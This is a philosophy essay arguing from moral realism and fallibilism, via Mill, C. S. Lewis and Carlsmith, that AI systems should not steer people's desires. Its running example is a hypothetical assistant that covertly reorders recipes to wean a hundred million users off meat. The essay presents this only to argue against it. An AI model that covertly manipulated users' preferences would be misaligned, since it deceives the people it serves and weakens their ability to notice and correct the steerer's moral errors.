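# Moral Fallibilism as a Realist Argument Against AI Steering Human Desires

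## Moral truth, human error and the steering of desires

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. The fallibilist argument gives them a reason not to use artificial intelligence (AI) to change what others want. According to the argument, whoever directs the AI may be wrong about which things are better, and changing the desires of a whole population can change the people who would have noticed the mistake, so that they no longer notice it. The argument is a reply to the view, which realism seems to support, that a machine should make people want better things if it could.

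### Truth and error in morals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. It gives the example that the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise appears to report a fact, much as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on human thought. The fallibilist argument needs that addition, so moral realism here means the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants.

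The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon, and would be even if everybody thought otherwise, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. For a realist, the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition in that it doesn't depend on what people think. Dancy (2011) makes the same point in *Moral realism*, saying that agreement can no more make an act right than it can make a bomb safe.

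Moral anti-realists deny all this, for different reasons. Some think moral judgments are neither true nor false. The philosopher A. J. Ayer compared "stealing money is wrong" to saying "stealing money!!" in a disapproving voice. Error theorists think moral judgments are claims about what is true, but that none of them are true, which is roughly what an atheist thinks about claims that God loves us. Others accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on people's attitudes, as the diamond's price does.

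The word "fallibilism" comes from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines it as the thesis that no belief, in ethics or elsewhere, has conclusive justification, so there is always room for rational doubt. Moral fallibilism applies this thesis to moral beliefs, holding that any of them may be mistaken, however well supported. It does not imply, as people often assume, that our beliefs are false or that we ought to feel unsure of them. A rational doubt can be available to someone who feels no doubt, like the tyrant who dies with a clear conscience.

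Fallibilism raises a puzzle for moral realists. Many moral truths, if there are any, seem as if they could not have been otherwise, and it sounds odd to call a belief fallible when it could not be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy addresses the same puzzle about 2 + 2 = 4. A person may have learned that sum by rote from an unreliable teacher, and learning that way could easily have produced a false belief about some other sum. The belief is fallible because of how the person came to hold it. The same is true of a moral conviction absorbed from parents and neighbours, even if that conviction could not be false.

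Fallibilism is easy to confuse with moral scepticism. The form of scepticism most relevant here is the claim that nobody ever knows any substantive moral belief to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Skepticism*, 2002). Fallibilists need not accept that. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) considers a sceptic who points out that anyone raised in a slave-owning society would probably have thought slavery acceptable. That is true, but anyone raised among flat-earthers would probably have thought the earth flat, and nobody concludes that we don't know it is round. On Williamson's account, a possible error destroys knowledge only when it lies close to our actual situation. A fallibilist can therefore know that slavery is wrong. It is harder to say whether anyone knows that eating meat is wrong, since thoughtful people with the same upbringing and the same facts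 still disagree about it.

Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral judgment varies with the standards of a group, so that "polygamy is wrong" might be true in one society and false in another. The fallibilist argument does not rely on the common inference that relativism supports leaving others alone. Most philosophers think that inference is a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004).

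Moral uncertainty is divided confidence between moral claims or theories. Somebody who is 60% confident that eating meat is wrong and 40% confident that it is permissible is morally uncertain, and would remain so after learning everything about what pigs feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives diet as a case where a person's choice may depend on how they handle such doubts. Fallibilism also applies to people who are quite certain of their moral views.

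### What counts as steering

Suppose an AI assistant with a hundred million users could quietly weaken their desire to eat meat. When a user asks what to cook, the assistant lists lentil dishes first and describes them warmly. It lists pork dishes last and describes them flatly, sometimes adding a detail that spoils the appetite. It never forbids meat or claims that eating it is wrong. After a year or two, many users want meat less, and if asked why, they would say that their tastes had changed.

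That is steering, which means acting to change what people want by means that do not depend on their seeing and weighing the reasons. The same assistant could weaken the desire for meat just as much without steering anyone. It could answer a question about how farmers keep pigs. It could argue openly that killing animals for food is wrong, and the user could argue back. Or it could help a user who has already decided to give up bacon and wants to stop craving it. The techniques in that last case may bypass reasoning, but the user has weighed the reasons for using them.

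Steering must be distinguished carefully from informing, because true statements can also steer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a person who tells someone about real recent plane crashes to keep them from flying. An assistant that brought up slaughterhouses only at dinner time would be doing something similar. Steering also doesn't have to be secret. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) emphasises that people have preferences about how their own preferences change, and on its account a person can be manipulated while knowing how the manipulation works. Such steering lacks the person's permission, and a line in the terms of service about "healthier recipe ordering" would not settle the matter.

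Realists and fallibilists are arguing about whether it is wrong to steer people towards better desires, so a neutral word like "steering" is more useful than "manipulation", which most people hear as a term of blame. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation.

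Much influence on desires is not steering, because nobody aims at it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes how a system that learns what its users like changes how it treats them, which changes what they do and, in time, what they like. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most systems that people use will affect their preferences whether or not the developers intend it. The distinction is less clear if a company discovers that its assistant has accidentally been putting people off meat, approves of the result and leaves the settings alone, because the continuing effect is then hard to call an accident.

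Deliberate influence is technically much easier to achieve than avoiding unwanted influence, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also points out. A developer can simply reward the system for the desired outcome. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the worry that a model which knows a user's values and weak spots could gradually shift that person's preferences while seeming only to serve them. None of this proves that an assistant could change something as settled as the taste for meat in a hundred million people. The example assumes this is possible because its question is whether an assistant should do it.

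### The simple realist case

Developers commonly train assistants to satisfy human preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this way of thinking "preferentist" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and find gaps in it. It is unclear what aligning a system with a person means once that person's preferences change, and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Both gaps matter here because a user whom the assistant has successfully steered is still a satisfied user. Someone steered from wanting pork to wanting lentils is content with lentils, just as they were with pork, so a developer cannot use preferences alone to decide which outcome is better.

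A moral realist can argue for steering desires on other grounds. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what people want, a desire can be bad even if the person who has it sees nothing wrong with it. Suppose the desire to eat meat is bad in this way, because satisfying it means killing animals that have a claim not to be killed. Then, other things being equal, the world would be better if people lacked the desire. Anyone who can make the world better with little sacrifice has a reason to do so. The assistant can do this by weakening the desire, so it has a reason to weaken it.

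The reasoning is short and fairly strong. If each of the hundred million users ate one fewer meal with meat each week, they would eat 5.2 billion fewer such meals a year. Steering also avoids the resentment that moral reform usually causes by taking away what people want. Millions of people would still want meat after a ban, while users who had been steered away from wanting it would have nothing to resent.

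In 2025 the medical ethicists Parker Crutchfield and Blake Hereth made a similar argument about ticks instead of an AI assistant in "Beneficial Bloodsucking", published in the journal *Bioethics*. The bite of the lone star tick can give people alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat with reactions ranging from hives to life-threatening anaphylaxis. The College Fix's *Professors' paper about spreading tick-borne meat allergy in humans prompts backlash* reprints what Crutchfield and Hereth call the Convergence Argument. They argue that an act is strongly obligatory, unless weightier reasons count against it, if it keeps the world from becoming significantly worse, violates nobody's rights and promotes virtuous action or character. Spreading the allergy, they argue, meets these conditions if eating meat is wrong.

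Crutchfield, who eats meat, told The College Fix that the paper was a hypothetical framework, not an endorsement of releasing ticks. Rainer Ebert and Christian Koeder published a reply in the same journal in March 2026, arguing that promoting the syndrome is wrong. In *Published today*, Koeder (2026) still reads the original paper as a theoretical scenario that highlights the cruelty of the meat industry.

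The assistant is milder than the tick because it makes nobody ill, but it goes further in another way. A person with the allergy may still long for a steak and complain about having to go without, while the assistant tries to change the longing itself. H. Sterling Burnett of the Heartland Institute objected that Crutchfield and Hereth merely assume that eating meat is wrong. This is a little unfair, because they argue only about what follows if it is wrong. But a product can't leave that question open as a journal article can. The assistant either reorders the recipes or it doesn't, and a company that reorders them is trying to change a hundred million people's desires based on its answer to the moral question. None of the conditions in the Convergence Argument concerns the chance that this answer is wrong.

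### The fallibilist argument

Arguments from human error have a long history in debates about toleration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* describes a tolerant person as someone who disapproves of something, has the power to stop it and deliberately refrains. The developer who thinks eating meat is wrong but leaves the recipes alone fits that description. In early modern Europe, John Locke defended religious toleration by arguing that the state cannot coerce genuine religious belief, so persecution is bound to fail. His argument is of little use against an assistant that, by assumption, succeeds without coercing anybody. An argument from some humanists of the Reformation period applies more readily. They asked whether anyone could know God's will so infallibly as to be justified in persecuting heretics. Their worry that the persecutor might be wrong remains however gentle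 and effective the methods become.

Applied to desires and set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. There are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.
2. Whoever steers people's desires may be wrong about those truths.
3. Steering on a large scale acts on one moral view and weakens the means of finding that view's errors.
4. The expected cost of an uncorrected error exceeds the gain from an earlier improvement.

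So there is reason for restraint, meaning a policy of not steering desires which still allows information, argument and help that people ask for.

Premise 1 is moral realism, which the fallibilist's argument shares with the simple case for steering. If there is a truth about whether eating meat is wrong, the developer can be mistaken about it.

Premise 2 applies moral fallibilism to whoever makes the decision, whether a company, a government or the AI system itself. It does not imply that they are probably wrong or that they know less than their users.

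Premise 3 is about what happens after a mistake. People find moral errors partly by living differently from one another and arguing about it, which is why John Stuart Mill thought it dangerous to silence even a false opinion. If a hundred million people lose interest in meat, few of them will check whether the case against it was sound. At the extreme, the result is lock-in, where one set of values becomes so dominant that it is very hard to revise. Open argument carries less of this danger because users who are unconvinced still want meat and can explain why they disagree.

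Premise 4 weighs the two outcomes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the steerer's view is mistaken, *L* the loss if people then live with the mistake uncorrected, and *G* the gain if the view is right and people improve sooner than they otherwise would have. Steering has the worse expected result when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

With a one-in-ten chance of error, *L* has to be more than nine times *G*. The fallibilist expects *L* to be large because the error lasts, and *G* to be smaller because steering only gets people to the truth sooner. If eating meat is wrong, people may later come to see that for themselves. But *G* still has to account for every animal killed in the meantime.

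The argument gives a reason for restraint, which other reasons might outweigh. It also doesn't apply to many forms of moral influence. Realists who favour cultivation, the deliberate encouragement of desires they hold to be good, can still teach and argue openly, as parents and schools do. The assistant can still tell anyone who asks what happens to pigs.

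## Why the argument depends on there being something to be wrong about

A warning that the developer may be wrong about eating meat has no force if there is no truth about eating meat. A developer who wanted the recipe assistant to leave people's taste for meat alone would therefore weaken the case for restraint by dropping premise 1 and denying that there is such a truth. The developer might be drawn to that denial because people often assume that those who believe in moral truth interfere with others, while those who doubt it leave others in peace.

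### Toleration without moral truth

Gordon Graham (1996), in *Tolerance, Pluralism, and Relativism*, argues that a belief in toleration fits better with objectivism than with relativism. Graham uses "objectivism" to mean the view that any question of value could have a right answer which reasoning might reach. This view is weaker than moral realism because it takes no stand on what moral facts are, but it still allows people to be wrong about questions of value.

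Graham's main example is Nietzsche, who thought objective moral truth was an illusion but did not conclude that all moral views deserve equal respect. If no view is truer than another, a superior view must be superior for some other reason, and for Nietzsche that reason was the assertion of a heroic will. A person with such a will might be confident enough to tolerate people with weaker wills, but could also suppress them without inconsistency. Mussolini could similarly hold that war, not reason, decides between cultures.

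The philosopher David Brink, whom Graham quotes, makes the point more generally. Someone with consistent and well-informed attitudes may still be intolerant, and an anti-realist cannot tell that person that the attitude is mistaken. For example, a developer might find meat-eating disgusting, have the means to make others feel the same, and claim no moral truth on the matter. An anti-realist may dislike this and try to stop it, but on Brink's account anti-realism gives the developer no reason to change.

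A relativist might answer that if one moral outlook is as good as another, we should leave other people's alone. Ressler (2008), in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, reports Geoffrey Harrison's reply that "as good as" is ambiguous. It may mean only that both outlooks are equally consistent, in which case nothing follows about how to treat anybody. Or it may mean that they are morally as good, but then the relativist is making a moral judgment, not just describing moral systems. Harrison's example is a doctor deciding whether to give a blood transfusion to a child whose parents object on religious grounds. Letting the parents decide is itself a choice the doctor has to answer for. A developer who leaves the recipes alone because "who are we to judge?" has made a judgment too. According to Ressler, David Wong does derive tolerance from relativism, but only by adding a principle of respect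 for rational autonomy, which a realist can accept just as easily.

Mathematics shows how belief in truth can support toleration. A mathematician who is sure that a theorem is either true or false still wants colleagues to attack the proof, because that exposes mistakes. Karl Popper thought that natural science advances by conjecture and refutation, which would require scientists to tolerate many views they think false. Graham, like Mill in his defence of free discussion, thinks that morality works in a similar way, so anyone who wants the truth has a selfish motive for letting others express views that seem wrong.

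The philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected the parallel with science. He argued that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas people disagree about morals because they live differently. They approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and seldom the other way round. Graham replies that this explains how people come by their moral beliefs without showing that the beliefs are neither true nor false. If people accept local custom uncritically, a realist would expect many moral errors and slow convergence on rejecting practices such as slavery and human sacrifice. Mackie's observation also helps the fallibilist. If people tend to approve of whatever they are used to, a population that an assistant has weaned off meat will probably come to think eating it is wrong, whether or not it is.

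Graham argues that objectivism makes sense of toleration for the sake of truth but doesn't require it. A person can, without contradiction, believe in moral truth and suppress everyone who disagrees. Tolerating error helps people find the truth only because of how the world happens to work, and it wouldn't help if God simply revealed the answers. The argument also doesn't protect every opinion, just as medical progress doesn't require a hearing for every folk remedy, and a society may sometimes put public order first.

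### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis gave a darker account of influence without moral truth in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He used the Chinese word *Tao* for an objective moral order that he thought the world's traditions had all recognised. Smilde writes in *C. S. Lewis* that Lewis's book begins from the older belief that feelings can fit or fail to fit their objects, so part of a child's education is learning to have the feelings that things deserve.

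One of Lewis's examples is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a standard that binds him as much as the boy. If he doesn't believe it but finds brave sons useful, he is producing a feeling in the boy for his own purposes. Lewis compared the first father to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper.

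Lewis then imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide the values of everyone who came after it. A small group, the "Conditioners", would choose those values. They would see conscience as something they manufacture, so they could hardly rely on it to decide which kind to make. Lewis expected them to follow their own impulses instead.

The Roman father can be wrong, as many people now think he was, and his son can appeal to the same standard to tell him so. The Conditioners have no such standard, because in their view "good" will mean whatever they cause people to think it means. But Lewis's contrast is about whether the teacher answers to a standard, while steering is about how someone changes people's desires. A company that quietly reorders recipes because it sincerely believes meat-eating is wrong shares the father's sincerity, but it still manages people the way the poultry-keeper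 manages birds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis in an essay on AI and the control of future values. Carlsmith argues that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, some people alive now could end up in a position much like that of the Conditioners. Carlsmith's best guess is that moral realism is false. If it is true, however, Carlsmith grants Lewis that people who had stopped believing in moral truth might act terribly by its standards and stop looking for it. Even if they happened to do the right thing, they would be imposing their own will on others instead of answering to a standard that applied to everyone. Carlsmith also agrees that a true standard would offer a kind of authority that anti-realists find hard to match.

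Carlsmith does not accept that anti-realists must be tyrants. Warning that we are all tyrants unless there is a *Tao* may frighten people into believing in one, but it is not evidence that one exists. The warning also conflates different kinds of influence. Suppose somebody can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty. Choosing to create Bob does not enslave him. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she resembles Bob is different, because Alice already exists and objects.

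Anti-realists can condemn what happens to Alice. They can care whether people consent to an influence, understand it and are free to avoid it, and they can care how it works. Carlsmith, for example, is happy for others to try thought experiments on him but not to adjust his neurons. Realism wouldn't excuse the break-in either. Carlsmith argues that even if there were a set of true values, it would not follow that anyone may brainwash people into holding them, just as Christians need not endorse inquisitions.

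Users who already like bacon are in Alice's position, so Carlsmith's reply gives anti-realists a good reason not to steer them. This reason differs from the fallibilist's, because altering Alice's brain without her permission would be objectionable even if the person doing it could not be wrong about paperclips. Carlsmith also admits that anti-realists have no obvious way to distinguish moral argument from conditioning, since both can look like ways of causing someone else to share one's preferences. Realists can say that two people in a moral argument are seeking a truth that either of them may have missed.

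### Whether anti-realists can make the same argument

Many anti-realists who think that moral truth depends on attitudes mean the attitudes that people would hold after reflecting with full information, and few mean people's current attitudes. People can easily be wrong about what their fully informed attitudes would be. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after fully informed reflection. On this kind of anti-realism, the belief is false by a standard that comes from people's own attitudes.

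A developer could make the same sort of mistake on behalf of a hundred million users. Carlsmith lists this mistake among the ways creating new minds could go wrong: the creators might not, on reflection, endorse the values they gave those minds. So an anti-realist can replace premise 1 with the claim that there are truths about what people would want on reflection, and much of the argument still works.

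But steering also changes the attitudes from which people reflect. Users who have lost their taste for meat might think carefully about the change and be glad of it, though they would have reached the opposite view a year earlier. If the later reflection sets the standard, steering can be made right by the attitudes it produces. An anti-realist can say that the earlier attitudes count, but those came from advertising, upbringing and the price of pork, and it is not clear why they should have priority. Realists avoid this difficulty because, on their view, if killing pigs for food is permissible, it remains so even when nobody wants bacon, just as the diamond remains carbon when nobody will pay for it.

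Realism also allows for a larger mistake. Imagine a society that keeps pigs in narrow crates. Its members know everything there is to know about pigs, have reflected fully on the practice, and still approve of it. If moral truth is whatever they would endorse on reflection, as the anti-realist view holds, they are not mistaken. A realist can say that the whole society is wrong. If realism is true, an AI system that had worked out exactly what everybody would want on reflection could still make this kind of mistake, which the anti-realist view rules out.

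Some anti-realists, called quasi-realists, try to keep the realist's way of talking about error. They accept expressivism, the view that moral statements express desire-like attitudes instead of describing facts, but try to explain why expressivists may still say things like "I think eating meat is fine, but I might be mistaken". Simon Blackburn, the best-known quasi-realist, thinks a person who says this is worried that their opinion would not survive an improvement in their outlook, such as better information.

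In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan grants that this account explains many of our worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which no such improvement would remove. Quasi-realists can think that other people's settled opinions may be wrong however much those people improve them. They cannot suspect themselves of the same error, because on their account, to be wrong oneself is to hold an opinion that improvement would dislodge. Each quasi-realist must therefore conclude that others can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that they themselves cannot. That would be an especially dangerous belief for someone about to adjust a hundred million people's desires.

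Defenders of expressivism have offered several replies. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, accepts that the worry is about smugness and tries to lessen it by treating smugness as a vice, with a corresponding virtue to cultivate. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, argues that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, and tries to explain what moral uncertainty is if moral statements express attitudes. If Beddor's account works, expressivists can accept most of premise 2, since a developer who is only 70% confident that eating meat is wrong has enough reason to hesitate.

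Anti-realists can therefore make a version of the argument that covers most of the errors people worry about, such as overlooked suffering and inconsistent sympathies. Their version does not cover errors that would survive any amount of reflection. This loss is smaller than it seems, because the fallibilist recommends waiting so that people can find their mistakes, and waiting would not help them find an error that no reflection could expose.

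### Fallible, but able to learn

Evolutionary debunking arguments suggest that a great many of our moral errors might be of this kind. Dale and Saad explain them with a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Debunkers think natural selection acted much like the pill. It shaped our values significantly, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped them reproduce. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched truths that hold independently of us.

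If the developer's conviction about meat is partly a product of human evolution, it is more likely to be mistaken. But the same is true of the users' opinions and of whatever they come to think in fifty years if the developer leaves them alone, so the evolutionary explanation helps the fallibilist less than it first seems to.

The fallibilist's inequality, *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, shows what is at stake. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each year of having the wrong desires is equally bad whichever view is wrong, and that a population steered into a mistake stays there for a century. Suppose too that if the steerer is right, people left to themselves would come round in *t* years. Then *L*, the loss from an uncorrected mistake, is 100 years' worth of harm and *G*, the gain from earlier improvement, is *t* years' worth, so restraint has the better expected result when

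*p* > *t* / (100 + *t*).

If people would learn the truth unaided in 20 years, restraint wins whenever the chance of error is above one in six. If they would learn nothing in the whole century, *t* is 100 and the chance of error has to exceed one half. The argument had been relying on a contrast between a lasting loss and a temporary gain, and that contrast disappears if people cannot learn. (Treating the two harms as equal is also kind to the fallibilist in this example, since a century of unnecessary lentils is surely less bad than a century of wrongful killing.)

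In its most ambitious form, the debunking argument concludes that our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. This leaves the developer no grounds for steering, since the argument also undermines the developer's own view, and no grounds for thinking that waiting would help. Dale and Saad regard debunking arguments that target all our values as arguably the least plausible kind, partly because it may be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn so much of what we believe.

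Other debunking arguments challenge only particular values. François Jaquet argues that our preference for our own species comes from tribal tendencies and is unjustified. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not universal benevolence. If Jaquet is right, meat-eaters should be less confident that pigs hardly matter. But a developer who finds his argument persuasive can present it to users openly. Users who accept it have learned something about morality by noticing where one of their beliefs came from, and the fallibilist needs people to be able to do this.

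Graham describes another way of learning, which John Rawls popularized in ethics as "reflective equilibrium". People test their principles against their considered judgments about cases and adjust each until they fit. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to cause suffering for trivial reasons may notice that preferring bacon to lentils is a fairly trivial reason to cause it. The method does not guarantee a single answer. Graham thinks that whether it can settle a dispute varies from case to case, and that we have no reason to assume in advance that it never will. A debunker will point out that both the principles and the judgments come from the same evolved minds.

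Anti-realists seem better placed here, because if our own attitudes settle what is right, examining those attitudes is a sensible way to find out. Street takes debunking as a reason to adopt a view of this kind. Dale and Saad doubt that this escapes debunking entirely, because the theory that morality depends on attitudes is itself a belief that evolution may have distorted. Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism is that it leaves us without the right sort of access to moral facts, but adds that mathematics and consciousness raise similar problems. Realists can fear deeper mistakes than anti-realists can, but they have more trouble explaining how anyone would discover them.

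### Whether realists are more tolerant in practice

The argument so far concerns what realists have reason to do. In *Should morality be abolished?*, Wright and Pölzler (2021) studied how people who treat moral questions as having objective answers actually respond to disagreement. They wanted to test a claim by "moral abolitionists", who think we should give up moral judgment because it makes us intolerant.

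In Wright and Pölzler's first study, 159 people recruited online read fifteen statements. Twelve were about behaviour, ranging from selling children on the internet to getting a tattoo, and three were about plain facts. Participants classified each statement as personal, social, moral or factual. They then considered two people who disagreed about it, and said whether one must be right and the other wrong. If they said yes, they considered the same disagreement between people from different cultures, and then between people living in worlds where God wills different things. The researchers counted participants as realists about an issue if they said at every stage that only one side was right. Participants also answered questions about tolerance, such as whether they would befriend someone who disagreed or shame someone for the behaviour.

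People were less tolerant about issues they considered moral than about social conventions, but the difference came from the moral issues they also considered objective. When they considered an issue moral but not objective, they were about as tolerant as they were about conventions. A second study, with 251 participants and simpler questions, found the same pattern.

These results count against the hope that belief in moral truth will make people tolerant, but the strength of people's convictions predicted intolerance much better than realism did. In the first study, with realism and perceived agreement held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in conviction went with a rise of 0.58 standard deviations in intolerance. The corresponding figure for realism was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. In the second study, the figures were 0.49 for conviction and 0.23 for realism,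 both statistically significant.

The third study gave 100 people a questionnaire about humility, which Wright and Pölzler take to include an awareness that one is prone to error. Humbler people were less intolerant, with a correlation of −0.32, and this held even for moral issues they regarded as objective. It is therefore psychologically possible to be both a realist and a fallibilist. But humbler people were also somewhat less inclined to be realists, so the two attitudes may be a little harder to combine than the fallibilist would like.

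All these figures are correlations from online surveys, so they cannot show that realism makes people intolerant or that humility makes them more tolerant. The measure of realism was also crude. In the first study, it classed only 60% of participants as realists about the chemical formula of water, which suggests that some understood the question differently from how the researchers intended. The same measure classed 9% as realists about eating factory-farmed meat, while 60% called it a personal choice. Most of the people whose desires the recipe assistant would change may not think there is anything about meat for its developer to be wrong about.

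## Mill's argument from fallibility, applied to desires

Knowing that one may be wrong is rarely a reason to do nothing. A developer who thinks there is a truth about eating meat and admits that the company may have missed it could still reorder the recipes, just as doctors prescribe drugs that may not work. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of when fallibility should hold people back. But he was defending the freedom to express opinions, whereas the recipe assistant changes what people want to eat.

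### The argument about opinions

In chapter 2, Mill considers in turn the possibilities that a silenced opinion is true, false or partly true. His argument from fallibility belongs mainly to the first, and goes roughly like this.

1. Anyone who wants to silence an opinion may be wrong in thinking it false.
2. People can correct their mistakes, but only through experience and discussion, because experience needs interpreting.
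3. Discussion corrects mistakes only if people hear the objections to what they believe.
4. So fallible people are entitled to rely on a belief only while others remain free to challenge it.
5. Those who silence an opinion take away that freedom, and with it their own entitlement to be confident that the opinion is false.
6. So nobody is entitled to silence an opinion on the ground that it is false.

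The first two steps support the rest. Larvor, in *On Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, describes them as the claims that people are fallible and that they are corrigible, meaning that they can correct their mistakes. If discussion never corrected anything, there would be little reason to insist on keeping it free. Mill only has to show that people have no better way of finding their errors, not that discussion always leads towards the truth.

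Mill summed up the argument by saying that all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility. By this he meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. Feeling sure of something, even of the existence of God, does not count. So a developer who is certain that eating meat is wrong can publish a pamphlet saying so without assuming infallibility. Developers do assume it if they program the assistant to leave out every argument in favour of eating meat, even if they seriously doubt that eating meat is wrong.

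Good character does not protect against this mistake. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the most just, open-minded and tender-hearted ruler of his time. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together. Mill advises people to ask whether they are wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius before they punish anyone for spreading an opinion.

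A developer might try to avoid the question of truth and say only that the world would run better if people wanted less meat. Mill answered this kind of argument from defenders of religion, who said that belief in God was too useful to question. He replied that the usefulness of a belief is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion as much as its truth does.

### Acting on beliefs that may be false

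Finocchiaro (2005), in *Mill's On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, counts ten objections that Mill answers in the chapter. The most serious is that people have to act on beliefs that may be false. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Someone who sincerely believes, after careful thought, that a doctrine is dangerous seems to be doing their duty by suppressing it, and it would be cowardly to hold back because other people once made mistakes.

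Mill accepts that people must act on their beliefs, but he sees a great difference between treating a belief as true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and treating it as true to prevent anyone from refuting it. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less confidence if people had not been free to question it. Physicists have since replaced Newton's account of gravity, and Larvor's list of certainties people have had to give up includes the belief that this account was the final truth.

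In the tax example, people who pay an unjust tax can still complain about it, and their complaints may get it repealed. If the government also banned criticism of the tax, it would lose its best means of learning that the tax was unjust. So Mill can allow governments to act on fallible beliefs, as long as they preserve the means of discovering their mistakes.

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, in a chapter of *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) on Mill's views on thought and discussion, objected that people silence opinions for many reasons that involve no claim to infallibility. The law may punish a libel even if it is true, and a government may suppress a doctrine without deciding whether it is true, because it thinks discussing it would do harm. He also argued that some beliefs are already certain enough. A law against denying that London Bridge exists would be silly, but its legislators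 would not be claiming infallibility, and it would not make anyone less sure of the bridge. The philosopher Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), was mostly unflattering about the book but thought that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*.

Mill could have accepted the point about libel. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, notes that Mill would not have let newspapers expose people's private immoralities even when the reports were true. On Macleod's reading, Mill is describing the rules that discussion needs to produce knowledge. Knowledge is one good among several, and others, such as privacy, may sometimes outweigh it.

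London Bridge is a harder case for Mill. He can reply that feeling sure of the bridge is not what he means by assuming infallibility. But if the phrase just means deciding a question for others without a hearing, then "all silencing assumes infallibility" is close to a tautology and gives a censor no reason to stop. The reason has to come from step 4, that confidence depends on open challenge, and London Bridge is a counterexample to step 4 because anyone can go and look at it. Mill made a similar exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. But nobody can check by looking whether eating meat is wrong, and Mill thought that three-quarters of the case for any disputed moral opinion consisted of answers to the case for its rivals. Stephen's objection therefore limits the argument, but the argument still applies to the subjects where Mill most wanted to use it.

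Haworth (2007) defends Mill in a similar spirit in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression* (*Res Publica*). Haworth agrees that the claim about infallibility is open to many objections but argues that they do not defeat the anti-authoritarian thesis at its core. That thesis seems to be Mill's claim that would-be censors "have no authority to decide the question for all mankind", which can be true even if Stephen is right about London Bridge. It also fits the assistant better than the claim about infallibility does, because a company could admit that it might be wrong about meat and still settle the matter for a hundred million people.

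### Why desires are a different case

In chapter 2, Mill thinks he has covered every case once he has dealt with true, false and partly true opinions. Macleod argues that Mill must therefore be talking only about claims that can be true or false, and about the ways people consider such claims together. A satirical cartoon may qualify, because it can help people think about a policy. Burning a flag does not, because it expresses anger without putting forward anything for discussion. A craving for bacon is also excluded, because it can't be true or false.

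In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that human fallibility and the value of diversity bear on how people live as well as on what they think. He also complains that people who agree that our understanding should be our own are reluctant to say the same about our desires. Jacobson, in *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties*, emphasises that the freedom Mill defended without qualification covered any "opinion or sentiment". Yet Mill concedes that nobody thinks actions should be as free as opinions, and Macleod concludes that the protection Mill offers in chapter 3 is weaker.

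If a desire cannot be mistaken in the way an opinion can, the fallibilist has to explain how changing it could hide a mistake. They can draw several explanations from Mill's work.

### Desires as evidence of what is desirable

One explanation is that desires are evidence. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill held that nobody can prove in the ordinary sense that something is good as an end, but that some considerations, mainly desire, can still persuade a reasonable person. Liberty Fund's *Mill's Utilitarianism* summarises his dictum as saying that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. Mill compared this with visibility, where the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it.

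Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible" is notoriously shaky. G. E. Moore pointed out in 1903 that "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. But Mill only needs desires to be fallible evidence of what is worth desiring. People who have had both money and friends, and find that they want friends more, have learned something about the value of each. If so, changing people's desires to improve their lives is like heating a thermometer to warm a room. The reading goes up, and anyone who relies on it will wrongly think the room is warmer.

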